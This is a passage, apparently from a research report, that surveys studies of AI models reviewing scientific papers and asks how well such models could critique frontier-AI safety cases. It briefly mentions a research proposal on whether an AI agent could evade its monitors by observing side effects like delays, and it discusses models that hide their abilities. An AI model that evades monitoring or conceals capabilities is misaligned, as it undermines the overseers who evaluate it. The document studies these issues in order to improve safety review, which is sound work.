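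The clearest benefit was in astrophysics citations, where SKEPTHICAL found 47 per cent of the errors and none of the other eleven systems found more than 27 per cent. It had no such lead in machine learning, apparently because the models had learned that literature well enough to spot many false citations from memory. Safety cases are probably more like the astrophysics papers in this respect, because a model won't have been trained on a developer's internal test reports.

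Claude Code could have downloaded the cited astrophysics papers, but it never did. A team that wants a model to check a safety case against its supporting documents should therefore require the check, because a model that only has access to the documents may not open them.

SKEPTHICAL's overall advantage is less certain. It beat GPT-5.5 with the long prompt by 9 points in astrophysics. But Zubeldia and colleagues also tried a 471-word prompt that only told the model what kinds of error to look for. With that prompt, GPT-5.5 found 69 per cent of the astrophysics errors and 76 per cent of the machine-learning ones. These rates were statistically indistinguishable from SKEPTHICAL's, though GPT-5.5 raised more false objections.

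In astrophysics, the numbers module identified 27 of the 36 numerical errors that SKEPTHICAL's reviews caught, but the mathematics module identified only 7 of 31. The general module, which just reads the paper, caught most of the rest. When the citation and numbers modules missed an error, it was usually because they had never selected the statement for checking. Choosing which statements to check is close to the problem of finding a weak assumption, and computer algebra doesn't help with that choice.

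Different systems often caught different errors. Whether SKEPTHICAL found a given citation or numerical error in astrophysics was almost unrelated to whether Claude Code found it. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and saw a similar pattern. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 and the worst found 30, but together the systems found 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. These results favour using a different model as a second critic for a safety case over running the same one again.

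### Errors that authors admitted

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the mistakes researchers actually make. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) tested models on real mistakes, using papers that their authors had withdrawn from arXiv, a public archive of preprints. The dataset contains 1,225 papers whose authors identified a specific error in a comment explaining the withdrawal. Zhang and Abernethy tested five models on 245 of these, about half in mathematics, and let each model report up to five problems per paper. A report counted as a hit only if OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both judged that it matched the author's explanation. Both judges were also among the five models tested, Gemini in a slightly earlier version, so each sometimes judged its own reports.

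Of the five models, o3 had the highest hit rate, at 48 per cent of the papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 39 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini were about one percentage point lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 11 per cent. It reported no problems in 65 per cent of the papers, even though their authors had withdrawn all of them because of a critical error. Its hit rate rose to 24 per cent when it received the papers' source text instead of PDFs, so a model may sometimes report no problems only because it had trouble reading the file.

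The scores also depend heavily on the judge. The hit rate for o3 would have been 80 per cent with Gemini as the only judge and 50 per cent with o3 as the only judge. Gemini guessed that an error in an unnumbered equation was the one the author had admitted in equation 13. A benchmark for safety cases would face the same problem whenever a critic's doubt resembles the known flaw but doesn't clearly match it.

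Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, applied stricter rules to a smaller collection called SPOT. It contains 91 errors in 83 papers across ten fields, and the original authors acknowledged every error. Thirty-two of the errors led to a retraction and the rest to a published correction. The models received each paper's text and images and had to give the location and nature of each error.

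| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 21.1% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.1% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.8% | 3.2% |

Precision is the share of reported errors that matched an admitted one. Five other models had recall below 2 per cent. These figures are averages, and results varied widely by kind of error. Given four attempts, o3 found 63 per cent of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1 found 44 per cent of the duplicated figures but less than 5 per cent of the errors in equations and proofs.

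Newer models do much better, at least on proofs. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 29 errors from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. The model found 55 per cent in a single pass. Google's tool, PAT, uses the same model but splits the paper into sections, devotes more computation to the dense ones and merges the results. It found 90 per cent. These figures aren't comparable with o3's 21 per cent, because the errors were a selected subset and the grader accepted any logically equivalent description.

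In one paper, Gemini on its own accepted a false claim that the main theorem depended on, but PAT constructed a counterexample. A critic of a safety case should similarly look for counterexamples to assumptions that sound plausible.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) points out that both studies of admitted errors used prompts designed to extract errors and did not test systems that write full reviews. The audit suggests that this makes a big difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro found over half of the proof errors in Google's test, but it found only 2 per cent of the planted mathematical errors in astrophysics when the prompt was a one-sentence request for a referee report.

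### Counting false alarms

Researchers have defined false alarms so differently that their figures are hard to compare. Son and colleagues counted every report that didn't match an admitted error as false, and by that count o3 made about fifteen false reports for each true one. Some of those counted as false may have been correct, although the team thought this very unlikely. Zhang and Abernethy had two models judge each report, and the judges confirmed about 30 per cent of o3's.

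Zubeldia and colleagues counted only the clearly false objections to clean papers, and most of the larger systems had rates below 10 per cent. Only 3 per cent of SKEPTHICAL's 106 objections to the 15 clean astrophysics papers were clearly false. But that leaves about seven objections per paper, and an objection can be true without threatening the conclusion. The models that judged the general objections also agreed only moderately with each other.

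Objections to the mathematics were the least reliable. Across the larger systems, 30 per cent of them were false in astrophysics and 67 per cent in machine learning. (Zubeldia and colleagues checked these objections with SKEPTHICAL's own mathematics module, which may have made SKEPTHICAL look better than it is.)

For safety cases, it would be more useful to know how often a critic reports a fatal flaw in a sound document. None of these experiments measured that, but *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) suggests that the rate can be very high. Three open models flagged most of the ordinary journal articles in the study as containing "clear errors", and one of them, Gemma 3 27B, flagged almost all of them.

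Long lists of objections also make recall look better. The version of GPT-5.5 that found 71 of the errors in Litvak's study made 512 comments on ten papers, or about 51 per paper. Litvak did not check whether the other comments were correct.

### Which errors are most like a bad assumption

Most of these errors are slips in calculation or reporting, and only a few kinds resemble an assumption that fails.

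| Kind of error | Resemblance to a bad assumption | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| "Error in assumptions" (Xi and colleagues) | Breaks a premise behind a main claim | Gemini found 44% of its own, GPT-5 63% |
| "Incorrect or incomplete analysis" (Xi and colleagues) | The analysis doesn't establish the claim | Gemini found 33% of its own, GPT-5 34% |
| Clear general issues (Zubeldia and colleagues) | Evidence is missing, or the method doesn't match the results | 41% in astrophysics, 45% in machine learning |
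| Clear citation errors (Zubeldia and colleagues) | Some extend a result beyond the conditions where it holds | 13% in astrophysics, 31% in machine learning |
| Omissions (Litvak) | Something the reader needs is absent | Accounted for all seven errors that no system found |
| Experiment setup (Son and colleagues) | A control is missing | Only 2 of 91 errors, too few to judge |

Errors in assumptions are the largest group in the FLAWS benchmark, at 361 of 713 errors. Xi and colleagues rank the models on this group but don't give hit rates for it. The figures in the table come from the filtering stage, when each model searched for errors it had planted itself. At that stage, Gemini found 61 per cent of its errors in proofs and algorithms, and GPT-5 found 53 per cent. Gemini did worse on assumptions than on these, while GPT-5 did better, so there is no consistent sign that assumptions are harder.

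The label is also broad. Gemini classified the change to the bidding formula as an error in assumptions, although a reader can point to the altered equation. Planted errors in general are limited because a critic can often find them by looking for contradictions between the few changed sentences and the rest of the paper, which still reflects the original version. For example, a critic doesn't need any astrophysics to notice that the abstract gives 0.35 and the body gives 0.34.

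A fragile assumption may leave no such trace. In the invented hacking case, every sentence could be true and consistent with the others, even if testing the AI model with one attempt per task and no tools failed to show its full ability. A critic would have to know that more attempts and better tools often raise scores, and realise that this undermines the conclusion.

Litvak's omissions come closer to an unstated assumption in a safety case because they add no false statements. In one paper, he deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a reader should wonder whether they had tried many analyses and published the best one, but no system flagged this possibility. However, the researchers had originally thought to include that statement, whereas the people who write a safety case may never have thought about the missing assumption.

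Natural errors avoid the problem of edited text, but the researchers excluded some of them. Zhang and Abernethy left out papers whose problem was unlikely to be detectable from the manuscript, such as unreliable data, a bug in the code or a conflict with new observations. Son and colleagues removed errors that a reader could confirm only with outside material. These exclusions make the tests fairer, but they also remove some of the most common ways for an assumption to fail. In addition, somebody had noticed each remaining error and the paper's authors had admitted it, which probably favours faulty equations over doubtful premises.

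It is hard to tell from these scores whether planted errors are easier to find than natural ones. o3 scored 48 per cent on one collection of admitted errors and 21 per cent on another, so the choice of papers and scoring rules can make a large difference even when no errors are planted. Litvak says it is unknown how well his planted errors match those in real papers, or how common each kind is.

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by planting the flaw before anyone writes the safety case. One team could run the hacking tests with a single attempt and no tools, then give the results to colleagues who write the safety case in good faith. The first team would then repeat the tests properly to see whether the assumption's failure changed the conclusion. The researchers would know which assumption was weak, but the safety case would contain no edited passages for a critic to detect.

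## Comparisons of model and expert judgement on which weakness matters

In Litvak's study, one critic made about 51 comments per paper, and a reader would have had to work out which of them threatened the conclusion. Few experiments have tested whether models can make that judgement as well as experts. The closest ones use research plans instead of safety cases. Like a safety case, a plan can fail because the evidence would not support the conclusion even if every test went as expected. But none of these experiments asked anyone to rank the premises of a single argument.

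### Passing or failing a research plan

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell sound research plans from unsound ones. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the hypothesis and experimental plan, without the results, from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. They labelled a proposal unsound if ICLR's reviewers had given its paper an average soundness score of 2 or less, and sound if the average was 3 or more. They dropped papers with middling scores or divided reviewers, which left 1,099 proposals, 458 of them unsound.

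Because the reviewers had seen the results and the models could not, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone, with one researcher per proposal. The published percentages imply that these experts called 241 proposals unsound and 86 sound, and agreed with the reviewers' labels on 260 (a kappa of 0.53). The two sets of labels differ on about one proposal in five, even with borderline papers excluded.

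Twelve models judged every proposal under two prompts. A neutral prompt asked for a structured assessment, and an aggressive one told the model to call a proposal unsound unless it was clearly strong. The table compares five of the models' judgements with the experts' labels. The figure before each slash is the share of unsound proposals the model rejected, and the figure after it is the share of sound proposals the model accepted.

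| Model | Neutral prompt | Gap | Aggressive prompt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 5.4 / 100% | 5 | 55.6 / 74.4% | 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.9 / 96.5% | 31 | 91.7 / 31.4% | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.4 / 100% | 35 | 83.6 / 52.0% | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0 / 91.4% | 43 | 96.2 / 9.1% | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4 / 69.8% | 43 | 100 / 0% | 0 |

These verdicts depend on a model's threshold and its discernment. The threshold is the level of doubt at which the model rejects a proposal, and discernment is how much more it doubts unsound proposals than sound ones. A lower threshold makes a model reject more proposals of both kinds. The gap in the table is the share of unsound proposals rejected minus the share of sound ones rejected, in percentage points. A model that rejects at random has a gap of about zero, however often it rejects.

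With the neutral prompt, LLaMA-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, rejected only 13 of the 241 unsound proposals and none of the sound ones. Of the proposals it passed, 27 per cent were sound, compared with 26 per cent of the whole set, so its approval gave almost no information. The aggressive prompt raised its recall on unsound proposals from 5.4 to 55.6 per cent and lowered its recall on sound ones from 100 to 74.4 per cent. Rejecting 55.6 per cent of all proposals at random would have accepted only about 44 per cent of the sound ones. LLaMA therefore had some ability to distinguish sound from unsound proposals, which its leniency under the neutral prompt had hidden.

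The aggressive prompt did not help the stronger models in the same way. It made Claude Opus 4.6 reject far more proposals, both sound and unsound, but the gap between the two rejection rates stayed the same, so the model became stricter without getting better at telling them apart. GPT-5.4 had one of the two largest gaps with the neutral prompt but rejected every proposal with the aggressive one. Even with the neutral prompt, 64 of the 124 proposals that GPT-5.4 passed were unsound.

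With the neutral prompt, the twelve models accepted an average of 74 per cent of the proposals that reviewers had labelled unsound and 92 per cent of those labelled sound. The aggressive prompt reduced these shares to 20 and 36 per cent. Access to the literature did little to help. ScholarEval, a tool that retrieves related papers before it scores an idea, still approved about 66 per cent of the unsound proposals at its strictest reported setting.

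Developers have since released stronger models, whose thresholds may be better. But a company could still choose a mild prompt to help its safety case pass, and an opponent could choose a harsh one. Anyone who relies on a model's judgement should first test the same model and prompt on some cases known to be sound and some known to be flawed.

GPT-5.4 did very well when the flaw was blatant. It approved 77 of 100 sound proposals, but only one of them after Ho and colleagues planted a severe mismatch between the hypothesis and the experiments in each. The unsound proposals it approved presumably had subtler faults. The scores also depend only on verdicts, so a model gets full credit for rejecting an unsound proposal even if its reason is wrong.

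### Choosing the better of two proposals

Asking a model to choose between two plans avoids the threshold problem, because the model can't pass or fail both. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models this way on proposals for AI safety research. One proposal was to measure whether an AI agent could evade its monitors more easily by observing side effects of the monitoring, such as delays.

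Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, then scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers worked on each question. They scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, revised their scores and said how confident they were. Baig and colleagues measured how often one researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched those of the two researchers in the other discussion:

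| Preferences | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| Before discussion, any confidence | 53% |
| After discussion, any confidence | 49% |
| Before discussion, strong confidence | 59% |
| After discussion, strong confidence | 68% |
| After discussion, strong confidence, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. Neither discussion alone nor weak or medium confidence increased agreement with outsiders. Peers therefore did not share most of the researchers' preferences, which is similar to the low agreement between experts on the collider's defeaters. The last figure comes from only 18 comparisons.

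For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. They also compared proposals for different questions, which gave them many more pairs, and limited each proposal to ten pairs. The final set had 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. Baig and colleagues therefore drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the original rater, and checked which score was higher. Measured this way, researchers agreed with the benchmark's labels 77 per cent of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, they agreed 83 per cent of the time.

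The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60 per cent. The worst scored about 41 per cent, and nearly all scored within the range expected from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were both near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

### Why the scores are so low

Noisy labels explain only a little of the gap. Suppose each pair has a right answer, and all researchers find it independently and equally often. Agreement of 77 per cent then implies that each researcher is right about 87 per cent of the time. A perfect model would score 87 per cent against their labels, and a model that scored 60 per cent would actually be right about 64 per cent of the time. This calculation could overestimate the researchers' accuracy, because they came from only two organisations and may share some mistakes.

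The researchers also had an advantage over the models, because they had talked to each other. A commenter pointed this out in the online discussion of *TASTE*, and one of the benchmark's creators agreed that, strictly, the models had been compared with pairs of people who had discussed the proposals. Another commenter calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

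The small sample is a bigger problem. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will score between about 40 and 60 per cent in 95 of 100 trials, so Fable 5's result is at the edge of that range. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would reach 60 per cent about half the time. The pairs also share proposals, so they contain less information than 92 separate pairs would.

Still, Fable 5's score probably wasn't just luck. It rose from 48 to 60 per cent as the model spent more effort on reasoning, and from 46 to 58 per cent in a harder version in which the model scored one proposal at a time. None of the other four models in that comparison improved in both versions. Kimi K3 reached 66 per cent when Baig and colleagues showed it the researchers' rubric and examples of their choices, but the same help lowered Claude Opus 5's score to 41 per cent. Models given examples often relied on shortcuts,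 such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked.

Reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and the models most affected tended to score lowest. This counts against the possibility that the models' taste is different from the researchers' but no worse, because someone with unusual but consistent taste would prefer the same proposal in either order.

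A more ambiguous result is that the models did worse when both proposals answered the same research question. Under the rubric, they were not supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but 42 per cent of their explanations for these pairs relied on it, compared with 5 per cent for the other pairs. Removing the question from the prompt raised their scores by 17 points, though this was tested on only 18 pairs.

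Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs that crossed questions. If that figure and its overall 60 per cent come from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the remaining 18. A model that scores this far below chance has noticed a real difference between the proposals and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, at least by the researchers' standards. A critic of the invented hacking case could make a similar mistake by ranking premises according to how directly they mention hacking, when the important premise is about how many attempts the testers allowed.

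Outside this benchmark, the evidence on taste is indirect. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write research proposals from literature up to 2025 and compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers in broad directions but fell far behind in concrete approaches. Choosing the weakest assumption also requires getting the details right, since almost anyone can say that a safety case's tests may be inadequate.

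Poor judgement by the model seems a better explanation than noisy labels or a consistent preference that differs from the experts'. It is unclear how poor that judgement is, because 92 overlapping pairs are not enough to distinguish weak judgement from guessing.

### When results decide who was right

Experts' preferences may be wrong, so it would be better to score a judgement by its outcome. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scored choices about which experiment to run next in this way. Models and human experts worked on eight problems in AI research, such as choosing data to train a language model. They described each experiment in words, and a separate AI agent, the same for all participants, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip.

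Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline. They compared how much computing time people and models needed to reach the same score. For example, if the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the model's multiplier was 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about one-thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The best models' multiplier had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. The multiplier is the clearest result in the models' favour because it compares them with the best expert on each problem and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the experiments.

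Jaffe and Sherburn's finding does not necessarily contradict the results on safety proposals, because the model in their experiment got feedback on its choices. After a poor choice, it saw the result and could try something else. The researchers deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and scores that are easy to check. A model that compares two written proposals gets no feedback, and neither, usually, does a critic that reads a finished safety case.

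Feedback is possible for some assumptions, though. If the hacking tests may not have drawn out the AI model's full ability, a critic could propose rerunning them with ten attempts per task and better tools. The result would show how much the assumption matters and help determine what to test next. A model that chooses experiments well might therefore be more useful when it can propose tests than when it only reads the safety case. It would have less advantage with an assumption such as "executives would shut the system down within seven days", which a developer can't quickly test under realistic conditions.

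### From proposals to assumptions

Researchers choosing between proposals have to weigh how important, tractable and new each one is. Differences in how they did this accounted for 21 per cent of the disagreements that Baig and colleagues identified in recordings of the discussions. Experts might agree more often when ranking assumptions, because the only criterion is the effect on confidence in the top-level claim. Another 17 per cent of the disagreements about proposals arose because somebody had misread the proposal, which a second reading can fix.

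Other disagreements would apply directly to safety cases. The largest group, at 23 per cent, came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave. Safety cases for frontier AI depend on these same questions. Two experts could fully understand an argument and still choose different weakest assumptions because only one of them expects models to hide their abilities.

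Ranking assumptions is also harder in some respects than comparing proposals. A model that guesses will be right half the time when choosing between two proposals, but only 2.5 per cent of the time when picking the weakest of 40 premises. The proposals were also complete texts, whereas the weakest assumption in a safety case may be unstated. Judging whether a plan is sound is closer to safety case review, since a plan is unsound when its experiments can't support its conclusion. But a model can reject such a plan without identifying which premise fails.

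### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have had experts and models independently rank the assumptions of the same safety cases. A related plan, *Appendix B — Grant Proposal*, concerns evaluations of research papers. It would compare the kinds of criticism that models and human evaluators emphasise, and check how many of the models' objections are valid. For safety cases, the experiment could work like this:

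1. Several experts and several models read each case with its supporting documents. Working alone, they write down the premises it needs, stated or not, and name the five weakest.
2. The organisers merge these premises into one list per case, remove duplicates and shuffle the order.
3. Everyone ranks the full list. For each premise, they also estimate how likely it is to be false, how much its failure would reduce confidence in the conclusion, and how sure they are of their answer.
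4. Experts discuss their rankings in pairs and revise them. Models do the same with other models, so that neither side has an advantage.

The initial lists would show who had found the unstated premises, and the later rankings would show who could tell which premises mattered once everyone had seen them all. The separate estimates would help explain any differences. If a model agreed with the experts about which premises were doubtful but not about what would follow if those premises were false, it would probably have misunderstood the structure of the argument. The organisers should give each model the list in several orders, because a first choice that changes with the order does not reflect a judgement about the premises.

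Researchers would need to compare the models' scores on the usual measures, such as the top-one hit rate and recall within the first few doubts, with those of experts who had not helped set the standard. If those experts chose the standard's weakest premise much more often than the models did, the models' judgement would look poor.

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 60 and 77 per cent, such a study would need about 110 independent comparisons in each group. Several pairs of premises from one case are not independent, so the organisers might need about 110 cases. There are probably fewer public safety cases than that for frontier AI, so they would have to include engineering cases and sketches. Reading a full case also takes much longer than the ten minutes that researchers spent on each proposal.

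A smaller study could focus on cases where experts and models disagree and the disputed premise can be tested. Before the test, each side would predict how much the result would change confidence in the conclusion. In the hacking case, a model might identify the weakest assumption as the one that the tests showed the AI's full ability, while the experts might choose the assumption that the tasks were realistic. The developer could rerun the original tasks with more attempts and better tools, then test the AI on more realistic tasks, and see which change raised its score more.

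## AI reviews in real peer review

Conferences and journals now have thousands of AI reviews of real submissions. Researchers have no list of the flaws in these papers to check the reviews against, because nobody planted them. Instead, they compare AI reviews with human ones, ask people how useful the reviews were, or look at what happened to the papers. These methods can show that a criticism was reasonable, but they rarely show whether a review found a paper's worst flaw.

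### Overlap with human reviewers

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, had GPT-4 comment on 3,096 papers from *Nature* and related journals and 1,709 submissions to ICLR. They also used GPT-4 to list the criticisms in each review and match those making the same point. On the journal papers, 31 per cent of GPT-4's comments also appeared in a given human reviewer's report, compared with 29 per cent of another human reviewer's comments. The figures for ICLR were 39 and 35 per cent. The result is mostly of historical interest because GPT-4 could then read only about half of a typical journal paper, but later studies still measure this kind of overlap.

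Overlap with human reviews is a poor measure of whether a critic found the decisive flaw. Suppose a critic makes ten comments on a paper, and a human reviewer also made four of them, such as requests for more datasets and clearer figures. The overlap is 40 per cent. It would still be 40 per cent if one of the critic's other six comments identified a fatal flaw that the human missed.

GPT-4 also raised only 11 per cent of the points that only one human reviewer had made about a journal paper, compared with 32 per cent of those made by three or more. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 recognises major issues, but reviewers may also repeat a complaint because it is easy to think of. A weak assumption that only one specialist notices is the kind of point that GPT-4 raised least often.

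To check whether the comments were generic, the team compared GPT-4's comments on one journal paper with human comments on a different paper from the same journal and broad field. The overlap fell from 31 per cent to 0.4 per cent, so the matched comments were specific to particular papers. The test is weaker evidence about the unmatched comments, because a generic question that no human reviewer asks won't match the reviews of any paper.

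A newer comparison, *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026), takes severity into account. It uses the versions of papers that reviewers saw, because authors often fix flaws before publication. GPT-5 raised 46 per cent of the human reviewers' concerns classed as essential, 34 per cent of those classed as recommended and 12 per cent of the minor ones. It was therefore more likely to raise serious concerns, but it still missed more than half of them.

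On the ICLR papers, GPT-5 covered 52 per cent of the human reviewers' concerns, while one human reviewer covered 27 per cent of the others' concerns. Much of GPT-5's coverage came from listing more concerns, with a median of 36 per review compared with 11 for humans. Its advantage mostly disappeared when Fichtl and colleagues allowed each reviewer the same number.

The matching method also makes a big difference. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) found that the same version of GPT-5 covered 93 per cent of the weaknesses in human reviews of ICLR and NeurIPS papers. A small model judged the matches, and some of the papers may have been revised versions. Revision would probably have lowered the figure by removing flaws that the human reviewers mentioned, so a more lenient judge is the likelier explanation for the high figure.

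### A review for every paper at AAAI-26

AAAI, a large AI conference, was the first to add an AI review to every paper under full review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe how GPT-5 reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, at a cost of less than a dollar each. It worked through five stages:

1. Story: the problem, the claimed contribution and whether the evidence supports it.
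2. Presentation: how clear and well organised the paper is.
3. Evaluations: the data, comparisons and statistics.
4. Correctness: the equations, proofs, algorithms and tables.
5. Significance: how the work compares with earlier research.

GPT-5 could run code in the third and fourth stages and search the web in the fifth. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The AI reviews contained no scores, and at least two people also reviewed each paper.

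Authors and committee members filled in 5,834 questionnaires about individual reviews, rating statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The main differences were:

| AI reviews compared with human ones | Difference in average rating |
|---|---|
| Better at identifying technical errors | 0.67 |
| More likely to raise points the reader had not considered | 0.61 |
| More useful suggestions about presentation | 0.54 |
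| More useful suggestions about research design | 0.49 |
| More thorough | 0.48 |
| More likely to overemphasise minor issues | 0.38 |
| More likely to contain technical errors | 0.22 |
| More likely to make wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 |

Responding was voluntary, and authors filled in 65 per cent of the questionnaires about human reviews but only 29 per cent of those about AI reviews. Some of the differences in ratings may therefore reflect who answered, although Biswas and colleagues found larger differences among authors than among committee members.

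About 47 per cent of committee members agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49 per cent agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 14 per cent said that it had changed their evaluation of the paper. In the written comments, the most common complaint was weak judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and impact. One author, who liked the review overall, said that it leaned toward "exhaustive checklists rather than contextual prioritization".

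The survey is good evidence that people found the reviews useful, since 54 per cent said so and 20 per cent disagreed. It is much weaker evidence about whether the reviews missed flaws, because readers can't mark a review down for missing a flaw they haven't noticed themselves.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 errors that a model had planted in papers from the previous year's conference. It found 64 per cent of them, while GPT-5 with a single prompt found 43 per cent. The improvement was largest for errors in the story, where detection rose from 35 to 67 per cent. This is encouraging for safety cases, because checking the story includes asking whether the evidence supports the main claim. As in other experiments with planted errors, the results depended heavily on how the researchers set up the model. They did not measure false alarms on unaltered papers.

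Of 154 errors about significance, the dedicated stage found 82, but the final review mentioned only 69. The system seems to have dropped some errors when it combined its notes. A team using a similar system on a safety case should keep the notes from each stage, because the final report may leave out a serious doubt.

### Experts' ratings of individual criticisms

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some of the criticisms came from the original human reviews and the rest from three AI agents, which could also read the supplementary files and code. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether it was significant, then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

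| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, highly significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

In the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human reviewer was statistically significant. The comparison may also favour the models, because each agent could make at most five criticisms, while the human reviews contained nearly nine on average. A reviewer who can make only five points will probably leave out the minor ones, though Kim and colleagues consider the limit a stricter test for the AI agents. Comparing the agents' criticisms with each human's five most important points would be fairer.

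Significance is the rating most relevant to finding a weakest assumption, but experts agreed on it least. When two scientists rated the same criticisms, they agreed on correctness 86 per cent of the time and on significance 60 per cent of the time (a kappa of 0.31).

In 37 of their 260 comments about weaknesses in the AI reviews, the scientists said that the AI had reported something as missing when the paper contained it. Claude, for example, objected that a study of future air pollution ignored a known bias in climate models, but the paper corrected for it in an equation and several lines of text. This kind of mistake is a particular problem when looking for unstated assumptions, because reporting one means claiming that something is missing.

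The most common complaint, with 54 comments, was that the AI didn't know what was normal in the field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail to reproduce its analysis. The expert called this irrelevant because CERN keeps such details internally and doesn't expect authors to share them. But a reviewer of a frontier AI safety case shouldn't dismiss a similar objection so quickly. Even if developers normally keep their test data private, the argument could depend on data that no outsider has checked. A model unfamiliar with this practice may be more likely to object to it than an expert who is used to it.

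About 26 per cent of the AI criticisms did not appear in any human review. The scientists judged 82 per cent of these correct, about the same as for the other AI criticisms, but rated a slightly smaller share highly significant. The models also missed many good human criticisms. A single AI reviewer raised 36 per cent of the human criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported, and all three together raised 59 per cent.

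### How alike the reviews are

Kim and colleagues compared every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. When both reviewers were AIs, about 21 per cent of the pairs of criticisms made the same point, compared with about 3 per cent when both were human. Some of this gap arises because the AI lists were about half as long as the human ones. If two reviewers share a fixed proportion of their points, halving both lists doubles the share of matching pairs. A fairer estimate is that AI reviewers were about three times as alike as human reviewers.

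This seems to conflict with the experiments on planted errors, in which different models often caught different errors. The limit of five criticisms may explain the conflict, because models that notice different things in a long review could still agree on which few problems to put first. If so, adding a second model would help a team find more doubts about a safety case but would be less useful for checking which doubt is most important.

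AI reviews of different papers also resemble each other. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) generated reviews of 60 ICLR papers and found that Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" for 22 per cent of them. The most common phrases in the conference's own reviews each appeared for fewer than 1 per cent of papers. Such a question can still be specific, depending on how it ends, but if it appears in every review, it gives little indication of where the main problem is.

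The effect was much smaller in practice. A detector labelled 21 per cent of the 75,800 reviews submitted to ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. The average similarity between reviews of different papers was 0.486 for these and 0.467 for the rest, on a scale where 1 means that the numerical representations of two reviews point in the same direction. Reviewers may have used more varied models and prompts than the researchers did, and the detector may have mislabelled some reviews.

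Model reviews also focus on different kinds of flaws from human reviews. In Liang and colleagues' study, GPT-4's reviews included requests for experiments on more datasets about twice as often as humans' reviews did. Humans were nearly seven times as likely to ask for ablations, which remove one part of a method to see whether it matters. The equivalent in a safety case would be to switch off one safeguard and see whether the others still stop an attack. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) finds that reviews by newer models and by humans share several main themes, but that complaints about weak comparisons with baselines are especially common in the models' reviews.

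*AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) reports the bias named in its title and recommends that human reviewers take it into account when they weigh criticism based on an appendix. If a model reviewing a safety case had the same bias, it might find many small faults in the supporting documents and pay too little attention to the main argument.

### Lenient and harsh verdicts

AI reviewers often score papers too generously. In Fichtl and colleagues' sample from ICLR, human reviewers gave an average score of 4.3, GPT-5 gave 6.8, and two open models gave 7.9. GPT-5 still ranked the papers in roughly the same order as the humans (a correlation of about 0.6), but the open models' scores had almost no relation to the human ones.

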